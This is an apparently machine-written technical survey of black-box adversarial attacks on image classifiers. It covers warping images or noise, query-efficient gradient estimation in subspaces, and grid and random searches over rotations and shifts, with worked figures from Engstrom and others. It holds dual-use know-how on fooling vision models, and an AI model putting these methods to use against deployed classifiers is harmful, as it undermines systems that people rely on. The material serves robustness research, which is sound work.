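# Black-box adversarial attacks that search over geometric transformations

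## Black-box attacks, queries and image warps

A black-box adversarial attack makes a machine-learning model misclassify an input using only the model's outputs. The attacker cannot read the model's weights or compute its gradients (the slopes that show how the output changes with each input value), so the attacker submits altered inputs and observes the outputs. An attacker can alter an image's pixel values directly, but a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. Some attacks therefore search over the few numbers that define a geometric transformation, such as a shift, a change of scale or a rotation, which takes only one number. A fixed rule then turns these numbers into a change across the whole image.

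The wider field of adversarial attacks grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. The same change could also fool another network trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described these changes as small but deliberately worst-case.

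For images, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give a definition with two conditions. An image x′ is an adversarial example for x if the classifier labels the two differently and if x′ looks like x to a person. A computer can check the labels. Nobody has a formula for "looks like", so most researchers put a limit on pixel change in its place, known as an Lp budget:

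‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

When p = 2, this is Euclidean distance. As p approaches infinity, the formula reduces to the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget of ε means no pixel value may change by more than ε.

Two images within a small pixel budget of each other look alike, but a pair can also look alike while differing by far more than the budget allows. Shifting a photograph of a picket fence sideways by one pixel may change every value along the edges of the pickets from dark to light, though a viewer would notice nothing. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, allow for this with a broader condition, which requires only that the altered image belong to the set that humans would accept as clean. A pixel budget is a special case of this condition.

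### What the attacker sees

A query is one input sent to the attacked model together with the output it returns. The output includes a score or probability for each class in the score-based setting, but only the predicted label in the decision-based setting. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

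Scores help an attacker because they show progress before the predicted label changes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the usual objective for a score-based attack, the margin loss, which is essentially the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attacker tries a change, keeps it if the margin falls, and succeeds once the margin drops below zero. An attacker who sees only labels gets the same label after nearly every small change and learns something only near the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. These decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026).

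Papers disagree about whether score-based or label-only attacks are the greater concern. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) treats score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues instead that most real systems withhold their scores and that label-only attacks hold up better against simple defences. It introduced the label-only Boundary Attack and applied it to two commercial classifiers from Clarifai.

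Queries take time and often cost money, so an attacker normally works under a query budget as well as a pixel budget. An attack fails if it uses up its queries without causing a misclassification. The average number of queries, the most common measure of efficiency, therefore depends on whether failures are counted. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on nine images in 100 queries each and fails on a tenth image after 10,000. The average is 100 queries if the failure is excluded and 1,090 if it is included.

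### How a warp moves pixels

A warp relocates the content of an image by a coordinate rule and then works out a value for each pixel of the result. With the origin at the centre of the image, Engstrom and colleagues rotate by an angle θ and shift by (δu, δv) as follows:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Three numbers specify everything here. An affine transformation is more general and has six, which people usually arrange in a matrix:

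```
| u' |   | a  b  c |   | u |
| v' | = | d  e  f | × | v |
| 1  |   | 0  0  1 |   | 1 |
```

The entries a, b, d and e produce rotation, scaling and skew, and c and f produce the shift. Each vector has an extra 1 at the bottom because a two-by-two matrix always leaves the origin where it is, so it cannot express a shift. With the extra coordinate (the "homogeneous" form), a shift becomes part of the multiplication, and applying two warps in a row is the same as applying the product of their matrices. Constraining the entries gives smaller families. Shift, rotation and uniform scaling together need four parameters, and shift and uniform scaling need three. Letting the bottom row vary gives the projective transformations, which have eight parameters and can imitate a change of viewpoint on a flat surface.

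In practice, software applies the rule in reverse. For each output pixel, it computes the point in the source image from which that pixel should take its value. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) explains that mapping source pixels forward can leave some output pixels without a value. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) uses the reverse mapping in a module that lets a network learn to crop or straighten its own input, and Engstrom and colleagues later used the same module to attack classifiers. The two directions are easy to confuse. The matrix in *Spatial Transformer Networks* maps output positions to source positions, so it is the inverse of the matrix above, and a rotation of 30 degrees in one convention is minus 30 degrees in the other.

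The source point rarely falls exactly on a pixel. The crudest remedy copies the nearest pixel. Bilinear interpolation instead averages the four pixels around the point, and weights each by

(1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).

Take a greyscale image of 33 by 33 pixels, with coordinates from −16 to 16, and warp it by a rotation of 30 degrees followed by a shift of (3, −2). The cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.866 and the sine is 0.5. What value belongs at output pixel (10, 6)? Undoing the shift gives (7, 8). Undoing the rotation gives

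u = 0.866 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 10.062

v = −0.5 × 7 + 0.866 × 8 = 3.428

The source point sits between columns 10 and 11 and between rows 3 and 4. With some invented brightness values for those four pixels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the average comes out like this:

| Source pixel | Weight | Brightness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) | 0.5362 | 200 | 107.2 |
| (11, 3) | 0.0356 | 180 | 6.4 |
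| (10, 4) | 0.4016 | 100 | 40.2 |
| (11, 4) | 0.0266 | 60 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 1.0000 | | 155.4 |

If the original image had a brightness of 40 at (10, 6), the warp has changed that pixel by about 115 levels. Attacks on pixels commonly use an L-infinity budget of 8 levels, which would rule out a change this large.

The same arithmetic sends the corner at (16, 16) to the source point (20.26, 9.09), more than four pixels beyond the edge. The image has no data there, so the software must fill in a value. In the deep-learning library PyTorch, the warping function *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample* can use zeros, which appear as black and are the default, the value at the nearest border, or a reflection, which takes the value from about as far inside the edge as the point lies outside it.

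The choice can affect what an experiment measures. Rotating a photograph can cut off some of its content and leave four black triangles in the corners, and either change could make a classifier fail when it would have handled the rotation alone. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with reflected borders and with a "black canvas", a black margin wide enough to keep the whole original image in the frame.

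### Warping the image and warping the noise

An attacker can apply a warp T with parameters φ to the input, so that x′ = T(x; φ). The parameters fully specify the attack, so anyone with the original image and the three numbers that define a rotation and shift can rebuild the adversarial example exactly. A pixel budget makes little sense here, as the worked example shows, so attackers limit the parameters instead. Engstrom and colleagues allow at most 30 degrees of rotation and a shift of roughly 10% of the image size. Whether a rotated image still counts as "the same image" is a judgement about what people and cameras ordinarily encounter.

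The alternative leaves the image in place and warps the noise that the attacker adds to it. The attacker takes a noise pattern r, computes T(r; φ), uses the result to build a perturbation that stays within ±ε at every pixel, and adds that to x. The Geo-TRAP attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) warps a single random noise frame into a different pattern for each frame of a video. The Lp budget still applies in full however much the noise is warped, and the viewer sees an unmoved picture with faint noise on it. But the warp parameters alone no longer determine the attack, because the attacker also needs a noise pattern, which may have as many values as the image.

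Filling the empty corners with zeros after a warp produces black wedges if the attack warps the image, but if it warps only the added noise, the corners of the image are unchanged. Success rates for rotated images and warped noise therefore describe attackers under different rules, and a higher rate does not necessarily mean a stronger method.

Two other families of attack use geometry differently. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) exploits the shape of the decision boundary, which is nearly flat close to most images. The attack adds random noise at a point on the boundary, records which samples flip the label, and averages the results to estimate the direction that crosses the boundary most directly. It does not move any pixels. Transfer attacks compute gradients on a substitute model that the attacker owns and, as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image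 Classification* (2026) notes, require no interaction with the target. Some of them randomly warp or resize the image while computing those gradients, a form of the "input diversification" that *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists among the ways to improve transfer. The warp is used only to compute the gradients and does not appear in the final image.

### From Manitest to the rotation attacks of 2017

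Researchers first searched for geometric transformations that change a classifier's answer as a way to measure classifiers. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured how far an image must be transformed before its predicted label changes, and used that distance to score the classifier's invariance. Engstrom and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Fawzi and Frossard were the first to observe that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks.

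Fawzi and Frossard use geodesic distance to measure how far a transformation moves an image. They imagine the image changing gradually, add up the small pixel changes along the way, and take the route with the smallest total. This puts rotations and translations on the same scale. Direct pixel distance is less suitable because, once a white shape on a black background no longer overlaps its old position, the distance is the same whether the shape has moved slightly or has moved far and turned over. The invariance score is the smallest geodesic distance that changes the label, divided by the norm of the image.

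They searched for the smallest fooling transformation on a grid of transformation parameters, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. The search adapts the Fast Marching algorithm and spreads outward from the untransformed image. At each step it takes the nearest grid point not yet settled, applies that transformation and checks the label. If the label has changed, the search ends. Otherwise, it updates the distances of the neighbouring points and continues. Because the search visits points in order of estimated distance, the first transformation that changes the label is approximately the smallest that does so.

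Manitest computes distances from the image alone and uses the classifier only for labels. This makes it what was later called a decision-based search, with one query per grid point visited, although Fawzi and Frossard did not present it as an attack. They capped the search at 50,000 iterations per image, a limit it never reached. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which they considered tolerable for up to six parameters, as in an affine transformation.

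Some of their results showed that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network and a classifier built on fixed "scattering" filters had almost the same test error (0.7% and 0.8%), but their scores for invariance to shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network cut its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised its invariance strongly. Even so, for images with average invariance or less, the transformed version that fooled the three-layer network was hard to tell from the original. The most important finding was that small transformations could fool these networks, which were themselves small by later standards.

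Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with ManiFool, which computes the classifier's gradient, keeps only the part that a geometric transformation can follow, takes a small step and repeats. This made it practical to work with large images and test networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Small and sometimes imperceptible transformations fooled those networks too. However, ManiFool needs gradients, which a black-box attacker does not have. Engstrom and colleagues, working at the same time, returned to methods that need only the model's outputs and found that a few random rotations and shifts were often enough to fool the model.

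## Why a smaller search space can save queries

Many score-based attackers estimate the model's gradient from queries and then follow it, much as an attacker with full access to the model would. This estimate takes more queries as the number of dimensions grows, so a smaller search space can reduce the number needed. Attacks that rotate or shift the whole input often have so few parameters that the attacker can try values without estimating a gradient, so the number of queries they need scales differently.

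### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

Let L(x) be a loss that the attacker computes from the model's scores and wants to increase, and let g be its gradient at the image x. A direction u is a pattern with one value for each pixel value in the image, scaled to length 1. To find how steeply the loss rises along u, the attacker adds a small multiple σ of the pattern to the image, then subtracts the same amount from the original, and compares the two losses:

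(L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) / 2σ ≈ u · g

If the losses are 2.006 and 1.994 and σ is 0.01, the finite-difference estimate of the slope is 0.6. Comparing L(x + σu) with L(x) instead uses one query per new direction rather than two, because the attacker needs to query L(x) only once. The original pair gives a more accurate estimate because the curvature of the loss adds about the same amount to both values and cancels in the subtraction. A smaller σ also improves accuracy, until the difference becomes too small to distinguish from noise and rounding in the outputs.

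The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time. For an image with 268,203 values, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) report in *Prior Convictions* that this takes 268,204 queries per gradient, even with the version that needs fewer queries. An attack normally needs many gradients.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random directions instead. Their attack adapts natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. For each of n random patterns uᵢ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, it makes a pair of queries and weights the pattern by the difference in the target class's probability P. The average is the gradient estimate:

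ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

The attack then changes every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of ĝ, clips the result to the pixel budget and repeats. In targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 99.2% and needed a median of 11,550 queries, far fewer than it would take to measure one gradient pixel by pixel.

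A smaller search space can save queries because an attack can succeed with a very poor estimate of the gradient. In one experiment in *Prior Convictions*, the attacker took a single step using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of pixel values and a random sign for the rest. This still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

### How much of the gradient the queries capture

A short geometric argument gives the cost (own derivation). Suppose the attacker measures the slope exactly along q random directions, all perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared slopes along a full set of d perpendicular directions add up to the squared length of the gradient. Since the random choice favours no direction, each one accounts for 1/d of the total on average:

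average share captured = q/d

The attacker can estimate the gradient by multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results. The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is the square root of the share of the gradient's squared length that the directions capture. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. With 100 directions in 268,203 dimensions, the share is 0.037% and the cosine is about 0.019.

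Now suppose the attacker searches only a k-dimensional linear subspace, which contains every pattern that can be made by adding multiples of k fixed patterns. Images built from solid square tiles are an example, with one number per tile and colour channel. Let r be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. The q directions capture q/k of that part, so

average share captured = rq/k, for q up to k

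Dividing this by q/d shows that the restriction multiplies the captured share by rd/k, so it helps only if r is greater than k/d. For example, if a subspace has 1% of the dimensions but holds no more than 1% of the gradient's squared length, the attacker would do at least as well searching the whole image.

A random subspace holds k/d of the squared length on average, so reducing the number of dimensions alone brings no expected gain. *Subspace Attack* (2019) tested attacks inside random subspaces on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images, with a fixed basis for each image, before moving on to better-justified bases. Random subspaces can still be useful in longer searches. In experiments on optimising matrices rather than attacking images, *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) found that subspaces chosen using the true gradient made faster progress at first, but random ones eventually caught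 up. An attacker with a small query budget may run out of queries before that happens.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, proved a similar result for attackers who see only labels. Like GeoDA, their attack works from the labels of random samples around a point on the decision boundary. The expected cosine is

c √r √(q/k)

where c lies between 0.64 and 1. In large subspaces c is about 0.8, so labels capture about 64% of the share that exact slopes would (own calculation). However, this applies only on the boundary, and the attacker spends further queries getting back there after each step.

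Li, Xu and colleagues measured a subspace that had one-sixteenth of the dimensions but held half the gradient's length. That is a quarter of the squared length, so r is 0.25 and the captured share rises by a factor of 4 (16 × 0.25). With 100 queries, the cosine should then double from about 0.02 to 0.04. They give 0.06, but this exceeds the upper limit of about 0.052 in their theorem.

Restricting the search to a smaller space had a large practical benefit in a test on 50 pairs of ImageNet images. The test compared a full-space attack with three restricted versions. One version enlarged small noise images into smooth patterns, another used low frequencies, and the third learned its subspace from the gradients of five other models on 280,000 images. An attack counted as successful once the mean squared pixel change fell below 0.001. Within 5,000 queries, the full-space attack succeeded on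 16% of pairs and the restricted versions on 36% to 42%. By 20,000 queries the gap had narrowed, with the full-space attack at 84% and the restricted versions at 96% to 98%. The learned subspace did no better than the two simple ones.

Restricting the search to a subspace also limits how accurate the gradient estimate can become. *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with very small steps, the average of such an estimator is the gradient's projection onto the subspace, so additional queries never recover the rest of the gradient. A full-space search can exceed this limit once the number of directions, q, is greater than rd (own derivation). With r = 0.25 and d = 150,528 dimensions, that takes more than 37,632 directions for one gradient, and few attackers could make that many queries.

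In principle, the ideal subspace has only one dimension, because the line along the gradient contains the whole gradient. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that, for a classifier, each gradient step lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. But that subspace depends on the model's own gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot compute. The attacker has to find a subspace that holds enough of the gradient without computing the gradient itself. Liu, Shi and colleagues learn an approximate subspace from a different model and auxiliary images, and restrict existing black-box attacks to it.

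### Favouring some directions over others

An attacker can also draw some kinds of direction more often than others without excluding any completely. The covariance of the distribution then determines how much the queries capture.

Changing the distribution of random directions helps very little if it still favours none of them. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Ma and Huang (2025) proved a lower bound on the error of an estimate from one random direction when the covariance is equal in every direction. Even with the best scaling, the error is at least (1 − 1/d) times the gradient's squared length, with the same 1/d as before (the scaling step is this report's own calculation). Directions of fixed length reach this bound, while the commonly used Gaussian directions have slightly higher error.

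Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived the error for any covariance. Let u be a random direction of length 1, let C be the average of uuᵀ, and scale g to length 1. If the attacker averages q independent measurements, their theorem gives the captured share as

(gᵀCg)² / [(1 − 1/q) gᵀC²g + (1/q) gᵀCg]

With one direction, the share reduces to gᵀCg, the variance that the distribution places along the gradient. The variances must add up to 1, so giving some directions more variance leaves less for the others. With very many directions, the share approaches the squared cosine between g and Cg, so the attacker needs a distribution that does not turn the estimate away from the gradient. A strongly concentrated distribution can work very well for the first hundred queries but poorly for the last hundred thousand.

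If C spreads its variance evenly over a k-dimensional subspace, the formula gives rq/(k + q − 1). This is slightly below rq/k because independent directions partly overlap. The table applies the formula to the example from *QEBA*, with 150,528 dimensions, a 9,408-dimensional subspace and r = 0.25 (own calculation). The mixed strategy takes half its directions from the subspace and half from the space perpendicular to it.

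| Source of directions | 100 directions | 10,000 | 100,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.07% | 6.2% | 39.9% | 100% |
| Subspace only | 0.26% | 12.9% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Half and half | 0.16% | 11.0% | 29.1% | 35.5% |

The formula also applies when the directions do not form a subspace. Patterns generated by a geometric rule, such as the warped noise frames that Geo-TRAP uses on video, also have a covariance. The test is still whether they have more variance along the gradient than unstructured noise does.

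Cheng and colleagues used the theorem to favour a direction taken from another model's gradient. Their attack adjusted the strength of this preference as it ran, and on the Inception v3 network it needed an average of 745 queries per success, compared with 1,309 for uniformly random directions. Fixing half the variance on the other model's direction gave an average of 1,119 queries and lowered the success rate from 97.7% to 96.5%, so relying too heavily on a useful direction can make an attack less successful.

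### Two tests from 2018

Before these formulas appeared, two papers tested whether simple assumptions about images could save queries. *Prior Convictions* starts from a proof that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the gradient could point anywhere. Any improvement must therefore come from prior knowledge, and the paper identifies two kinds. The "time prior" is that the gradient changes little between steps. In an NES attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The "data prior" is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so one number can be used for a whole tile of pixels.

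The resulting attack borrows from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the result of the action taken. It keeps an estimate v of the gradient's direction. In each round, it adds a random pattern to v and subtracts the same pattern from v, uses two queries to find which version raises the loss more, and moves v towards that version. It then moves the image a step along v and carries v into the next round. With the data prior, v has one value per tile and colour channel, and the attack enlarges v to the image's size before each query.

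The tiles were 6 pixels wide, which reduces the search space from 268,203 dimensions to about 7,500. By the condition above, searching the smaller space is worthwhile if it holds at least about 2.8% of the gradient's squared length.

The untargeted attacks on Inception v3 used 10,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The reported query averages cover only successful attacks. The last column also includes failed attacks, counting each as 10,000 queries (own calculation).

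| Budget | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| L-infinity | Time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 2,730 |
| L-infinity | Time and data priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 1,530 |
| L2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 5,370 |
| L2 | Time prior | 30.4% | 2,690 | 4,910 |
| L2 | Time and data priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 3,120 |

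Under the L-infinity budget, the time prior succeeded on many images where NES had failed. These harder images raised its average query count, so it appears to save nothing unless failures are counted too. Adding the tiles as a second prior cut the failure rate by more than half under the L-infinity budget and by about half under L2.

On the VGG16 network with an L2 budget, however, the attack with both priors failed more often than NES (17.2% of images versus 11.6%), although its successful attacks took fewer than half as many queries. The experiment reused settings tuned for Inception v3, so the tuning, rather than the priors, may explain the higher failure rate.

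In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) chose a different subspace. They used the discrete cosine transform to write a perturbation as a sum of cosine waves, and kept only the waves that vary slowly across the image. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 1/64 of the dimensions, or 2,352 out of 150,528.

They first used an attack with full access to the gradient to check whether this small space still contained adversarial examples. The attack fooled the classifier on every image, although the mean squared pixel change was about 2.5 times as large as in the full space. Success fell to 95.5% with 588 dimensions and to 56% with 147. Random noise also fooled the classifier most efficiently at around 1/64 of the dimensions.

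In black-box tests of targeted NES attacks, Guo and colleagues kept half the frequencies in each direction, or a quarter of the dimensions. The median among successful attacks fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444, while the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. For the label-only Boundary Attack, an automatic procedure chose the frequency range for each image, and the median fell from 4,020 queries to 1,128. Part of this second saving came from fixing one of the step sizes, which reduced the queries per iteration from two to one. The median number of iterations fell by a factor of about 1.8, compared with about 3.6 for queries (own calculation).

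They also cite a finding by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker that perturbing only the high frequencies does not bring the same benefit. This follows from the condition on r if high frequencies hold little of the gradient, even though the search space can have just as few dimensions.

Cheng and colleagues tested restriction more cleanly by running the same random-direction attack with and without a 7,500-dimensional tiled subspace. They used 1,000 images, an L2 budget and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages again exclude failed attacks, but few attacks failed.

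| Network | Whole image: success, queries | Tiled subspace: success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.1%, 910 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8%, 749 | 100.0%, 372 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 673 | 99.7%, 429 |

Searching a smaller space saves queries, but the saving is much smaller than the cut in dimensions, which was about 36-fold for Inception v3. One reason is that the subspace leaves out part of the gradient. Another is that a small step raises the loss in proportion to the cosine of its angle with the gradient, which is the square root of the share of the gradient's squared length that the step captures. If each step uses a fixed number of directions, capturing four times the share only doubles the progress per step (own calculation).

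Recent attacks still use low-resolution search and image frequencies. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) searches over 50-by-50-pixel perturbations and enlarges them to 224 by 224. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) identifies the dimension of the search space as a main bottleneck for a family of label-only attacks, and uses the image's frequencies to choose a starting direction without querying the model.

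### Trying parameter values directly

The condition on r applies to small changes added to an image. It does not carry over to large warps of the image itself, because rotating a picture by 30 degrees does not produce 30 times the pixel change of a one-degree rotation. With only a few parameters, the attacker can ignore the gradient and test candidates one by one. (A search without gradients can also work on pixels: Square Attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help.)

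The simplest method is a grid. With m values on each of n axes, the number of queries is

mⁿ

A grid search with ten values per parameter has 1,000 candidates for a rotation combined with horizontal and vertical shifts. An affine transformation has six parameters, which gives a million candidates, and a projective transformation has eight, which gives 100 million. Doubling the number of values per parameter multiplies the queries by 8 for three parameters and by 64 for six. A coarse grid may miss a narrow range of angles that would have fooled the model, unless the attacker has a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the score can change between grid points.

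Random search has a different cost. Suppose that a share p of the allowed transformations fools the model on a particular image. Each random try misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here k is the number of tries, not the dimension of a subspace. The table gives the chance of success with ten tries and the number of tries needed for a 90% chance (own calculation).

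| Share of transformations that fool the model | Chance with 10 tries | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | 11 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 45 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 230 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 2,302 |

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. Adding skew to a search over rotations and shifts makes a grid with ten values per parameter ten times larger, but it affects random search only by changing p. If skewed images fool the model more often, random search needs fewer queries despite the extra dimension. If fooling transformations are rare, ten tries will usually miss them, and the attacker needs either many more queries or scores that show which candidates are close to fooling the model.

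Each image has its own p, so an average over many images can mislead. For example, if 40% of transformations fool the model on half the images in a test set and none do on the other half, the average p is 0.2. If every image had a p of 0.2, ten tries would succeed 89% of the time. Here, they succeed almost always on the first half and never on the second, so the overall success rate is just under 50%, and more tries cannot raise it above 50%.

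## Rotating and shifting the input image

The simplest geometric attack rotates and shifts an image slightly, then checks whether the label has changed. Engstrom and colleagues measured how often this works and how much searching it takes, in a paper that appeared online in 2017 and at a conference in 2019. The attacker searches over rotations of up to 30 degrees and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. Black pixels fill any areas the transformation leaves empty.

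### Ten random tries against 200 gradient steps

Two of their three search methods need only the model's outputs. Worst-of-k draws k random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With k = 10, this takes ten queries per image. No draw depends on an earlier result, so an attacker could send all ten at once. The predicted labels alone would be enough to tell whether any had worked.

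The grid search uses five values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 candidates. Neighbouring angles are 2 degrees apart. Neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.

The remaining method is a gradient attack, which needs full access to the model. It starts from random values of the three numbers, computes which small change to them would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this 200 times. Gradient attacks are usually the strongest method for attacks on pixels.

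The table gives the accuracy that remained on undefended models. The MNIST model was a small convolutional network, and the models for the other two datasets were residual networks, a deeper convolutional design.

| Attack | Queries per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
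| Gradient attack | needs gradients | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid | up to 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, 200 steps of the gradient attack did about as much damage as a single random transformation, and on CIFAR-10 they did slightly less. Ten random tries did more damage than the gradient attack on all three data sets.

These accuracies count images that the model misclassified before any attack. Excluding those, the grid search fooled the ImageNet model on about 59% of images and the CIFAR-10 model on 97% (own calculation). Ten random queries are enough for most of the ImageNet successes, fooling the model on roughly 37% of images, while the other 22 percentage points require a search of hundreds of candidates. On about 41% of the ImageNet images, the full grid search uses all 775 queries without success, so it averages at least 320 queries per image even if the successes took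 no queries.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. The 31 angles alone reduced it to 71.0% on MNIST, 24.7% on CIFAR-10 and 45.0% on ImageNet, while the 25 shifts alone reduced it to 89.8%, 66.2% and 60.4%. Combining the two mattered most on MNIST, where shifts alone fooled the model on at most 10% of digits and rotations alone on at most 29%, but the full grid of combinations succeeded on over 73%. At least 35% of the digits therefore fooled the model only when rotated and shifted together (own calculation).

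The "standard" models had already been trained on shifted images, because normal training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet uses random crops. When Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet model without random crops, its accuracy under the grid search fell to 16.5%, about half that of the standard model.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, ran the same 775-point search on networks they trained. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.1% to 9.5%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it fell from 95.5% to 18.9%. The CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was somewhat higher than the earlier 2.8%, but the networks and training details differed.

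They also tested whether 775 candidates are enough by trying a finer grid with ten values per shift and 75 angles, or 7,500 candidates. The finer grid took nearly ten times as many queries but lowered accuracy by only a further 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. They ran this comparison on models trained to resist rotations and shifts, where a coarse grid is most likely to miss a successful attack.

### Why gradients fail with three parameters

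The gradient attack does not fail because its gradients are wrong. Bilinear interpolation is differentiable almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to the angle:

dL/dθ = Σ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ)(∂x′ᵢ/∂θ)

The first factor is the effect of pixel value i on the loss, and the second is how fast that pixel value changes as the image rotates. The result describes the loss accurately only for very small rotations, so it gives no information about the loss 15 degrees away.

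In a made-up example, a model's loss on an upright photograph is 0.2. Rotating the photograph clockwise raises the loss to 0.5 at 6 degrees and lowers it to 0.1 at 12. Between 18 and 21 degrees, the loss jumps to 3 and the model gives the wrong label. A gradient attack that starts at 3 degrees climbs to 6 and stays there, because any small rotation from there lowers the loss. The 2-degree grid search succeeds because it tests both 18 and 20 degrees. A random angle falls in the range that fools the model 5% of the time, so an attack that tries ten random angles succeeds 40% of the time.

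Real images behave much like this one. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss over rotations and sideways shifts for several images from each data set and found many low peaks. MNIST had fewer peaks but had large flat regions, where the gradient is too close to zero to guide the attack. They also marked which angles fooled ImageNet classifiers on 50 random photographs. These angles were scattered among others at which the classifiers were correct. Yang and colleagues made the same kind of chart for 100 CIFAR-10 images and found a similar pattern.

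The attack probably did not fail for lack of steps. Yang and colleagues report step sizes of 0.3 degrees and 0.03 pixels, so 200 steps cover 60 degrees and 6 pixels, the full width of the allowed range on CIFAR-10 (own calculation). The attack could have reached any transformation in the range, but following the slopes did not lead it to the right one.

Why, then, do gradients work so well on pixels? Part of the answer is that a pixel attack does not have to go far. If it changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction helps, the loss rises by about

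ε × Σ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i. Suppose that each slope averages only 0.000005 per brightness level. With ε at 8 levels and 268,203 pixel values, the total is still 10.7, more than enough to change most labels (own calculation, and it assumes that the slopes stay the same over the 8 levels). Tiny changes add up because there are so many of them. A rotation has one slope for the angle and must move a long way to achieve anything, far beyond the region that the slope describes.

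The number of dimensions probably also helps pixel attacks in another way. At a local peak, the loss must fall in every direction. This happens easily with three parameters, but with hundreds of thousands, some direction more often still leads up. Engstrom and colleagues likewise suspect that the low dimension makes the uneven loss such an obstacle. Earlier experiments on pixel attacks had found that different local peaks tend to have similar heights, so it hardly matters which one an attack reaches.

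Yang and colleagues also found that grid search was more effective than a gradient attack. On a CIFAR-10 model with 91.8% clean accuracy, the gradient attack lowered accuracy only to 89.9%, while grid search lowered it to 69.7%. However, they had trained the model on examples made by the same kind of gradient attack, which probably made it more resistant to that attack in particular.

A black-box attacker therefore loses little here by working without gradients. Estimating each of the three slopes would take two queries, so 200 steps would take 1,200 queries (own calculation). Searching the complete grid takes fewer queries and gives a much better result.

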